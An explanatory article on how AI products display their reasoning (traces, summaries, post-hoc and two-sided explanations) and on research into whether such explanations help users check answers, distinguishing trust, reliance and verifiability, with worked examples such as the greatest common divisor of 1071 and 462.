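# What users need from explanations of AI reasoning, and whether understanding the steps helps

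## What AI systems show of their reasoning, and what understanding a step means

An explanation of AI reasoning is text that accompanies an AI system's answer and describes how the system reached it or gives reasons to accept it. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and then generate new text piece by piece. Many recent ones, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer, and the products that use them may show the user some version of it.

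People read an AI system's reasoning steps for different reasons. A programmer may want to find where a plan went wrong, while a student may care more about the method than the result. Often, readers have to decide whether to act on an answer they could not have produced alone. Researchers have tested whether the displayed steps help with any of this, but their experiments measure such different things that the results can look contradictory until terms like "understanding" and "trust" are defined.

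### Forms of display

The table below gives the answer to a short problem in five forms. The problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both exactly, and the answer is 21. The summary is modeled on a sample in *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models. The other entries are invented examples.

| Display | What the user sees |
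|---|---|
| Answer only | 21. |
| Reasoning trace | Need the GCD. List the factors of 462: 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 11, 14, 21... this will take a while. Use Euclid instead. 2 × 462 is 924. 1071 − 924 = 157, no, 147. 3 × 147 is 441, and 462 − 441 = 21. 7 × 21 is 147, nothing left. So 21. |
| Reasoning summary | Applied the Euclidean algorithm. Line 1: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. Line 2: 462 = 3 × 147 + 21. Line 3: 147 = 7 × 21, with no remainder. Result: 21. |
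| Post-hoc explanation | The answer is 21 because 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22, and no whole number above 1 divides both 51 and 22. |
| Two-sided explanation | For: 21 divides both numbers exactly. Against: 42 is larger and also divides 462, so 21 would be wrong if 42 divided 1071 as well. |

The Euclidean algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues this way until the remainder is zero. The last remainder before zero is the answer. This works because any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 147, the remainder when 1071 is divided by 462, and any number that divides both 462 and 147 also divides 1071. Each division therefore replaces the pair with a smaller pair that has the same greatest common divisor.

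A reasoning trace is the full text that a model produces before its final answer. The trace in the table includes an abandoned method (listing factors) and a slip (157) that the model corrects in the next words. Real traces can be far longer. OpenAI says its models' reasoning ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the trace. If the summary were based on the trace in the table, someone who read only the summary would not learn about the abandoned method or the slip.

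A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after it has an answer. The one in the example multiplies back from 21, a step that does not appear in the trace. A two-sided explanation is a post-hoc explanation that argues both for and against the answer. The objection in the example fails because 42 is even and 1071 is odd, but the reader has to notice that. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares these five displays and calls the two-sided form a "dual explanation".

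Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish a trace from the form in which a user sees it. A trace can be shown as a plain sequence of steps, a plan with its execution underneath, or a series of smaller problems. They point out that even a perfectly accurate trace can make it hard for a reader to locate an error.

### What products show in late 2026

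Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the full trace of their leading commercial models and provide a summary instead. Anthropic states that the text it returns is "never the raw chain of thought" (chain of thought is another name for the trace). A separate model writes the summary. Anthropic says it summarizes partly to prevent misuse. On Claude 5 and later models, developers must request even the summary. Otherwise, the programming interface returns an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers can pass back to the model but cannot read. On several recent models, Anthropic may also refuse requests meant to elicit the internal reasoning in the answer.

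Users of the Claude app can open the summary more easily. When thinking is on, they can click an expandable "Thinking" section above the response. Anthropic recommends reviewing the summary to help with verification, and experiments with readers have tested this use.

OpenAI's programming interface has much the same policy. It withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. In OpenAI's published sample, the user asks for the capital of France. The answer is one sentence long, while the summary is four sentences, mostly about how to word the reply, including whether to add "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is famous. The summary would not help a reader check much, although a question this simple leaves little to check.

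ChatGPT no longer always finishes reasoning before it starts to answer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 7 October 2026 GPT-6 can begin an answer while it continues to reason or use tools, and add further findings later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says this feature is not available in the Pro setting. On 16 October, Pro users got several agents, which are copies of the system that carry out parts of a task in parallel. Users can follow the agents' progress and open finished tasks to see what each agent did.

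A company may show more of a model's reasoning in one product than in another. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained in the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that they now received only headings. One user gave the same model a twelve-coin weighing puzzle through both Codex and the paid programming interface. Codex returned lines such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the paid interface returned whole paragraphs. These are users' reports from one point in time, and OpenAI may have changed the display since.

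According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide to the programming interface for its Gemini models, the interface returns only the final output by default, with summaries of the model's reasoning available as an option. The summary may be empty, for instance when a question was so simple that the model hardly reasoned. Agent Studio, a workspace for developers, shows summaries by default in a "Thoughts" panel. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says at one point that users can view the "full thinking process" there, but its instructions for the panel describe summarized steps.

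The same guide includes a sample summary for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0. It is written in the first person ("My gut tells me to try factoring") and solves the equation by factoring, then by the quadratic formula, then by completing the square, before substituting the result back in. Both this summary and OpenAI's shorter sample read like someone working through a problem, so a user cannot tell from the tone whether a text is the trace itself or a summary of it.

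Some models whose weights anyone can download and run provide full reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues give DeepSeek R1 as an example. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models also provide them, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the raw text to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. In late 2026, users of the leading commercial products see a summary or no reasoning at all, so experiments on full traces test a display that those products do not offer.

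### Three abilities behind one word

A step is one unit of displayed reasoning. In the arithmetic example, the natural step is one division. Researchers have also defined a step as a sentence, a subproblem or, for an agent that operates software, a single action. Understanding a step can mean judging whether it is right, knowing whether the model relied on it, or being able to reason that way oneself.

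Suppose that line 2 of the summary read 462 = 3 × 147 + 31. A reader who multiplies 3 by 147 gets 441, sees that the remainder should be 21, not 31, and correctly judges the step to be wrong. Some readers will only suspect an error somewhere. To pass a stricter test, which researchers call localization, a reader must name the line that contains the error. Reporting an error in working that has none is a false alarm. These tasks involve only the text on the screen, and they would be the same if a person had written it.

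Knowing which steps the model relied on requires knowing how it produced the answer. Accounts of the Euclidean algorithm often use the pair 1071 and 462, so the answer may have appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model could perhaps produce 21 without using the displayed divisions. One way to investigate is to replace 147 with 157 in the working, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. Someone who reads a finished summary cannot do this. If the answer stays at 21, it probably did not depend on that number, unless the model corrected the change along the way.

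Readers can easily confuse this with structural understanding, which is Lim and colleagues' term for seeing what role each displayed part has and how the parts depend on one another. A reader with structural understanding sees that the 147 in line 2 is the remainder from line 1. That dependence is between lines of text, and it holds whether or not the model needed either line to arrive at 21.

Removing the display and asking for the greatest common divisor of 1989 and 867 tests whether a reader can reason that way alone. A reader who understands the method divides 1989 by 867 to get a remainder of 255, then divides 867 by 255 to get 102, and 255 by 102 to get 51. The answer is 51 because it divides 102 exactly.

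Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so an experiment on one ability gives no direct evidence about the other two. A reader with a calculator can confirm every line of the summary without knowing why 462 is divided by 147, and will then be unable to apply the method to 1989 and 867. A person who knows the algorithm by heart may miss a 31 that should be a 21, because the line has the expected form. Neither of them can tell from correct arithmetic whether the model used it, and there is evidence that written reasoning can be an inaccurate account of what determined a model's answer. A developer could find out which lines of a proof affect the model's answer by altering them and rerunning the model, even without being able to check the proof.

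### Faithfulness, trust and reliance

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. Every statement in the table's post-hoc explanation is true, and a reader can check most of them in a minute, but the explanation would be unfaithful if the model actually reached 21 by the route in the trace. A faithful explanation can also describe flawed reasoning. Suppose a model settled on 21 merely because 21 divides both numbers, and never looked for a larger divisor. A faithful explanation would include that gap, which a careful reader would want to know about.

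Trust here means how confident a user is that a system's answers are right. It is an attitude, and researchers can measure it with a rating scale. Reliance is a behaviour, accepting an answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, while overreliance means accepting wrong ones. Not all papers use these terms this way. Palod and colleagues, for example, define "appropriate trust" as trusting correct answers and distrusting incorrect ones, and they measure it by asking people to judge each answer, which makes it close to appropriate reliance.

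For example, an AI system might answer 100 questions and get 50 right. Reader A accepts 45 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones, while Reader B accepts 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. A accepts 90 answers to B's 50, and by that count trusts the system more. But only 50 of A's 100 judgements are correct (45 right answers accepted, 5 wrong ones rejected), the same as the average from tossing a coin. B makes 80 correct judgements (40 right answers accepted, 40 wrong ones rejected). An explanation that led B to judge answers as A does would raise B's trust but make B's judgements less accurate.

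Palod and colleagues also use a measure called false trust, which is the share of wrong answers among those a person judges correct. For A that is 45 out of 90, or 50%, and for B it is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Overreliance is the share of all wrong answers that a person accepts. Of the 50 wrong answers, A accepts 90% and B accepts 20%.

A drawback of both accuracy and false trust is that they change with the quality of the AI system, even when the reader's habits stay the same. If the system improves until 90 of its 100 answers are right, A still accepts 90% of all answers, and B still accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A is now correct 82 times (81 right answers accepted, 1 wrong one rejected) and B 80 times (72 and 8). A's false trust has dropped from 50% to 10%. A is now more accurate than B, but is no better than before at telling right answers from wrong ones.

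Sensitivity is the name for that last ability, apart from any general leaning towards acceptance. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise. Its symbol is d′, read "d-prime":

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. For A the two shares are equal, so d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.9) = 0. For B it is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. Neither value changes when the system improves, because the shares stay the same. A reader who rejected 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would also score 0.

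However, a high d′ does not guarantee low overreliance. Suppose a third reader, C, uses the system with 50 right answers and accepts 47 of them, along with 23 of the wrong ones. C's d′ is about 1.66, almost the same as B's, but C accepts 46% of the wrong answers, compared with B's 20%. The two readers can tell right from wrong about equally well, but C needs less evidence to accept an answer. Which habit is better depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

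## Theory: explanations that win trust and explanations that allow checking

How much evidence a reader needs before accepting an answer depends partly on habit and partly on what the explanation provides. An explanation may make the answer sound credible, or it may give the reader something to test. Researchers studied this difference decades before language models, when people still wrote the rules that AI systems followed.

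### Explanation and justification

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which gave advice by applying rules that people had written. One, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, helped doctors adjust doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one. The usual way to explain such a program was to translate its code, or a record of the steps it had just run, into English. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, objected that a doctor could learn from such a translation what the program did, but not "why what the system is doing is a reasonable thing to be doing".

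Suppose the program lowers a dose because the patient's potassium is low. A translation of the code would report exactly that. A doctor who asks why potassium matters needs to know that low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, so an ordinary dose can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmer knew this when writing the rule but left it out of the code because the program runs equally well without it. Programmers could attach a prepared sentence to each rule, but someone would have to update the sentences whenever the code changed.

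Swartout (1983) described XPLAIN, a system that wrote an advice program from a model of the medical facts and general principles for giving advice. It recorded how it turned these into code, and could go back through that record when a doctor asked for a justification. A language model has no such record, because its behaviour comes from training and not from rules that someone derived. If a user asks it for reasons, it writes a post-hoc explanation.

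*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) found that researchers on explainable AI rarely defined justification. It cites Biran and McKeown as an exception, for whom an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" In the greatest-common-divisor example, the trace has the form of an answer to the "how" question, while the post-hoc explanation, which multiplies back from 21, answers the "why believe it" question. A reasoning summary also reads like an account of how the model got there, but a user about to act on the answer mostly wants to know whether to believe it.

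Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that whoever gives an explanation has to choose what goes into it. People rarely want the full chain of causes behind an event, just the one or two that explain why it happened instead of what they expected. A lender could use that freedom to blame a refusal on the applicant's post code when the post code is a proxy for a legally protected characteristic. The explanation would sound reasonable, and the applicant would be less inclined to contest the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that explanations should be part of a dialogue in which the recipient can argue back.

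### When the provider wants compliance

Providers and users can want different things from an explanation even when both act in good faith. A symptom checker is an app, usually a chatbot, that asks about a person's symptoms and suggests a cause and what to do next. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) describes this conflict. The user wants to know what is causing the symptoms. The provider explains so that users will trust the app enough to follow its advice on where to seek care, which takes pressure off health services.

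*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) distinguishes explaining a model's prediction from explaining the real-world fact it is meant to predict, and blames much of the field's confusion on researchers who don't make clear which one they are explaining. A chatbot that says it suspects a migraine because the headache came on slowly is explaining its prediction, but the user wants to know what is causing the headache.

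Woodcock and colleagues found that explanations from ten commercial symptom checkers were typically one sentence long. Some named the one or two symptoms that had counted most towards the suggestion. Others gave the number of people with the same symptoms who had received the same diagnosis. To test such explanations, they showed 750 healthy people in the UK a three-minute video of a simulated chatbot. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. It gave one of those two kinds of explanation, stated which symptom would have changed the diagnosis, or gave no explanation.

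The kind of explanation made no statistically significant difference to trust for either disease (P = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis). The disease made a clearer difference, even among people who saw no explanation (P = 0.006). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about a disease, but a P value of 0.09 is weak support for that.

The researchers judged the explanations by how much people trusted them, with questions about faith in the system, willingness to follow it, satisfaction and comprehension. A false explanation that people found convincing would score well on this scale. One version told viewers that 8,217 people with their symptoms had received the diagnosis. The researchers chose a large number because smaller ones had made the AI seem less advanced in pilot interviews. A patient has no way to check such a figure.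 Another version said the chatbot would have suggested migraine if the scalp and jaw did not hurt. This gives a patient a little more to check, such as whether the jaw really hurts. The experiment could not show whether this helps people catch errors, because the video never presented a wrong diagnosis.

### Questioning instead of justifying

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that research on explainable AI has focused too much on winning users' trust. They divide the field into two cultures, BLUE and RED. The names come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses. They are also loose acronyms for the purposes in the first row of this table.

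| | BLUE explanations | RED explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible models, legal issues, trust in predictions, ethical issues | Research on data, exploring models, debugging models |
| Main audience | Lay users, customers, patients | Developers, AI researchers, expert users |
| When people read them | Mostly while the system is in use | Mostly during training |
| Desired qualities | Simple and easy to understand | Faithful to the model and data, and useful for taking action |

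Their example is a model that estimates a person's risk of dying from Covid-19, which health authorities might use to decide who gets a vaccine first. The BLUE perspective is the patient's or doctor's, who needs to understand the model well enough to trust it. The RED perspective covers what researchers can learn about a new disease from the model, and how developers can test and repair the model.

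Biecek and Samek argue for RED because many AI systems have turned out to have flaws, and explanations written to reassure customers are poor tools for finding them. The tools that do help can be too complicated for lay users. According to Biecek and Samek, this makes them harder to publish, because reviewers often ask for tests with a wide range of users even when the tools are meant only for developers. They also reject the idea that a complex model has one true explanation. Two models can predict equally well but behave quite differently, and two methods of explaining the same model can reveal different aspects of it. They want developers to compare several explanations and look for disagreement, which a single simple explanation would hide.

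The division is less tidy than the paper's title suggests, because a citizen who disputes a credit decision belongs to the BLUE culture but is also questioning the decision. Most RED methods require technical skill, and some require access to the model's parameters or training data, so they offer little to someone using a commercial chatbot. Biecek and Samek acknowledge that the cultures are simplified types and that some methods serve both. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) keeps the two colours but divides blue into two shades, for audiences with more and less expertise.

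### The case for winning trust

Someone who cannot check an answer still has to decide whether to act on it, and rejecting good advice leads to avoidable errors. Suppose a person working alone gets 60 of 100 decisions right, and an AI system gets 95 right. The person would make 40 errors by ignoring the system and 5 by always following it. An explanation that persuaded the person to always follow the system would prevent 35 errors, even if it contained nothing the person could check.

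*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a more extreme case, in which the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. A person who is unsure and goes along with the AI has surely behaved sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Yet under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the person relied on the AI inappropriately because its answer was wrong. Fok and Weld call that definition outcome-graded and prefer a strategy-graded one, under which reliance is appropriate when the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. They compare it to seeing the best doctor in the world, which is not a mistake just because the treatment goes badly.

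This kind of trust may not need an explanation. Buijsman reviews the philosopher Robbins's argument that any requirement to explain applies to particular decisions, not to algorithms as such, since nobody expects people to explain everything they do either.

The benefit depends entirely on how accurate the system is. If the system gets only 50 of 100 decisions right, the same persuasive explanation adds 10 errors instead of preventing 35, and the reader cannot tell from the text which is happening. A record of the system's past accuracy on similar cases would be better grounds for trust, and knowing where it fails would be better still. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who leave the camera's automatic exposure on for most scenes but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) take a similar position in *Explanation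 in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA. They accept persuasion as one goal of explanation, but say it should come only from an understanding of how the system works, the mistakes it can make and the safety measures around it.

### The experiment that prompted a rethink

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations might have worked simply by getting people to agree with the AI more often, in which case using the AI alone would have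 worked better.

Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They ran experiments with 1,626 online workers on three tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two tasks, participants decided whether a beer or book review was positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the admission test for US law schools. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned extra bonuses only for accuracy above 90%, so they could not earn one by always agreeing with the AI.

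On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, which is complementary performance. When highlights showed evidence for the recommended answer as well, accuracy was 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer, a precursor of the two-sided explanation, did not significantly change average accuracy.

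The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They became more likely to accept the AI's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to see, which may have taught participants to rely on it less.

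The AI in these experiments was a small language model trained to classify text. Current systems are far more capable, so the results don't indicate how often people would accept wrong answers from them. But the results do make it hard to treat a rise in agreement with the AI as proof that explanations help.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld, who had worked on that experiment, later proposed a reason for the result. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, in practice by reducing the effort of checking it.

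They compare two cases in which the AI highlights part of a text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so. Reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the praise at the beginning, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. The highlights may well show what influenced the AI, but they don't show whether it was right.

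Spotting a bad explanation does not always help either. An AI can be right for the wrong reason, so someone who rejects an answer because its explanation is flawed may be rejecting a correct answer. If the answer is wrong, the person still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images with help from a poor AI that is right 10% of the time. Its explanations are so good that both people can always tell when it is right. When it is wrong, they sort the image themselves, which Avery does with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Avery therefore gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, of the images right, and Blake gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the outcome-graded definition, but Blake still gets nearly half of the images wrong.

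To support their theory, Fok and Weld listed 29 combinations of study and task from earlier experiments. They judged that 24 used explanations that did not allow checking. In 21 of these, there was no complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did not do better than either alone. The other three showed complementary performance, but they also did so without the explanations. The remaining five combinations used explanations that did allow checking, and all five showed complementary performance. The list fits the theory well, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. The five also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, two of them let people interact with the AI.

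Such explanations work best for tasks that are slow to solve but quick to check. Finding a way through a large maze may take a long search, but checking a path that someone has drawn only requires following it. Computer scientists have studied many problems of this type, and call the information that allows a quick check a certificate.

A certificate may support only one of the possible answers. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, a valid path proves that it does, but a path that runs through a wall leaves the question open, because another path may work. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them does not help much. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the reader could compare them. However, the reader would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

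They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it allows checking. For instance, the post-hoc explanation for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 lets a reader confirm the answer however the model reached it. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the same method will work on the next thousand problems.

Verification also depends on the reader. Fok and Weld draw on research about group problem solving, in which a group accepts a correct solution only if its other members know enough to recognize it. The explanation for 21 does not help someone who does not know what a common divisor is. For matters of taste or judgement, there may be no correct answer to recognize.

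### Costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had already tested a related idea. They treat overreliance as a choice, though perhaps not a conscious one. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort but risks an error, or spend effort checking it or working out the answer themselves. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, as it often did in earlier experiments, many people will simply accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

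They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. In the first study, some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. As the researchers had predicted, showing the path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes of 10 by 10 squares. It reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, which were hard to solve alone. They had also expected a reduction in 25-by-25 mazes but did not find one.

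Participants accepted more wrong answers when the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was drawn on the maze. The list had the same content but was more work to follow, and people who received it did no better than those with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

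Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the last study, the researchers estimated how much pay each participant would give up for an explanation by having them choose repeatedly between a maze without one for 100 credits and a maze with one for fewer credits. Participants would give up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

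These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance, but the conditions were unusually favourable to explanations. Anyone who followed the path to the end would find the error in a wrong answer. Real explanations can contain errors that readers can't detect from the text, or can leave out the part that matters. The task was also a low-stakes puzzle with a definite answer, which some participants enjoyed. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know how far the results apply to high-stakes decisions or open-ended tasks.

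A simplified version of their account fits into one line. Checking is worthwhile when

q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, q is the chance that a check will catch an error if there is one, and c is the cost of the check, including time and effort. If p is 0.1, L is $50 and q is 0.6, a check saves 0.6 × 0.1 × $50, or $3, on average, so it is worth making if it costs $2 but not if it costs $5.

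An explanation that points to the right passage in a source might reduce c from $5 to $2. One that makes errors impossible to miss would raise q to 1, and the check would then be worth $5. An explanation that is only persuasive changes neither c nor q, but it can change the user's estimate of p. Suppose fluent reasoning convinces the user that the chance of an error is 0.02 when it is 0.1. The user then values the check at only 60 cents and skips it, although it costs $2 and would save $3 on average.

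The formula also shows why people might reasonably check less as AI systems improve. If p falls to 0.01, the same check is worth 30 cents, and a $2 check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cost more than about $333. This assumes the user bears the loss. An employee who loses $5 when an error costs the company $50 has little reason to check, even when the company would want them to.

The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms. If a check leads the user to reject 5% of right answers, and each mistake costs $20, the average cost is 0.05 × 0.9 × $20, or 90 cents. The original check is then worth $2.10 instead of $3, barely enough to cover a cost of $2.

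### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. Mathematicians and AI systems can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every definition and step explicit. A small program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. For someone who wants to use the theorem, q is close to 1 and c is close to zero, however long or difficult the proof is.

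People still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone writes a definition that nothing satisfies, for instance, the program will still accept a proof about all the objects that fit it. But reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

A well-known example is the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on very long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of the calculations. Hales then led a project that wrote out the whole proof formally and finished checking it by computer in 2014.

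Anyone who only needs to know that the conjecture is true can rely on that check, but someone who works through the proof may also see why it is true and be able to use its ideas on other problems. Few everyday questions have such precise answers. There is no formal definition of the right dose of digitalis for a particular patient, so a doctor checking a dose still needs reasons that a person can test.

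## Interviews and surveys: what users say they need

Besides reasons they can test, users of an AI system may want to know how often it is wrong or who built it. Researchers have collected such questions by interviewing designers of AI products, listening to people think aloud as they used one, and surveying people about chatbots. The findings are a guide to what an explanation should contain, though people don't always use the information they ask for.

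### The XAI question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated an explanation as the answer to a question and tried to list the questions that users of AI products might ask. They first used surveys of the technical literature to compile the methods then available for explaining a model, such as listing the features that counted most towards a prediction or showing similar examples. They then matched each method to the questions it could answer, starting with four types of question (how, why, why not and what if) from earlier research on software that reacts to its surroundings. They found two more types while matching, and added another three about a system's data, output and performance.

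The table below applies the nine categories to a chatbot, using invented questions. In the example, someone tells the chatbot that a nine-year-old washing machine needs a £150 repair, and it recommends buying a new one. Liao and colleagues wrote before reasoning models existed, so the last column extends their categories to a newer kind of display.

| Category | Question to the chatbot | What the reasoning trace for this answer can offer |
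|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did you learn about washing machines from? | Nothing reliable about training data, though it may mention web pages the model opened |
| Output | Can you compare running costs too? | Very little, and it is quicker to try |
| Performance | How often is your advice on repairs wrong? | No error rate, because it covers one case |
| How | How do you generally choose between repair and replacement? | One example of a method, which may differ next time |
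| Why | Why should I replace mine? | Stated reasons, which may not be what determined the answer |
| Why not | Why not repair it? | An answer only if the model wrote down why it rejected a repair |
| What if | What if the repair cost £80? | Perhaps a calculation that the reader can redo with the new price |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would make you recommend a repair? | A threshold, if the model worked one out |
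| How to still be this | How far could the price of a new machine rise without changing your advice? | Again, only a threshold that the model happened to work out |

Liao and colleagues used the bank in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, most of whom worked on different products. Each chose a product and listed the questions its users asked, then went through cards with the bank's categories. Of the 170 user questions collected, 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside another 22, such as a request for an article's summary, because they applied only to a particular product. The remaining 24 gave them five new forms of question, including how the system would change over time and what a technical term meant.

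The practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" questions highest. Users tended to ask them after a surprising result, when they wanted to know why the system had not produced the one they expected. Most available methods could explain only why the system produced the result it did. One practitioner, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, complained that an explanation would list an item's boot cut as the reason for its poor prospects but not show whether a skinny cut would sell.

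A reasoning trace can do better, because a model may write about several options before choosing one. If the washing-machine trace weighs the repair against the machine's age, the owner can see why the model rejected the repair. The trace won't include a cheaper repairer if the model never considered one. A summary is less useful here, because rejected options are an obvious thing to cut. The owner can ask the chatbot "why not?", but the reply is a new post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful.

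A single trace can't show users how often a chatbot is wrong. The answer may come with a confidence figure, such as 96%, but that figure needs checking too. To test it, someone would have to collect many answers with the same figure and see whether about 4 in 100 were wrong. Personal experience is also a slow way to find out. If a chatbot gets 14% of answers wrong, a user still has about a 5% chance of seeing 20 right answers in a row.

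### From designers to end users

The people at IBM were answering on behalf of users. They knew what customers had asked them, but the rankings reflect the judgements of designers at one company, mostly about tools for analysis and decision support. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting questions from users directly.

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, studied 12 art historians. Each spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while searching museum collections with an AI tool that finds similar images, on a task from their own research. The researchers did not encourage them to talk about explanations, so any questions came from trying to use the tool. Three researchers then compared the transcripts with the 49 questions in the latest version of the question bank and discussed each match until they agreed.

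The study added 11 questions, two of them in a new category for the user interface, such as what a particular button does. Participants repeatedly asked where the images came from, what range they covered and how many the tool could return. They also wanted to know why the tool showed certain pictures before they had searched for anything and whether it learned from what they did, and they often asked who had made it. The study does not rank these needs, and art historians may care more than most people about the origin of an image. But a reasoning trace would answer few of the new questions. A company's documents are the place to explain who is responsible for a chatbot and whether it trains on conversations.

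Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They chose people with varied knowledge of birds and AI, from beginners to ornithologists and AI developers. In interviews of about an hour, they asked participants what they wanted to know about the app, how they used it, and what they thought of four mock-up explanations. People with a background in AI or a strong interest in birds were the most curious about how the app worked, but all 20 wanted practical information that would help them get better results from it.

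### Checking one answer

Eight of the bird-app users asked to see how confident the AI was. Some also wanted more detail in its answers. When several birds sing at once, for instance, a list of species doesn't show which sound belongs to which bird. One participant suggested marking the part of the recording that the app had attributed to each species. This would make the answer easier to check, because the user could listen to those few seconds and compare them with a known song.

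Users of language models make similar requests. In *From keywords to semantics* (2025), a study of how people view language models as a way to find datasets, participants wanted to know where the model searched, how it used their query, what its limitations were and how confident it was. They already double-checked its results, and some tried versions of the same query on several models.

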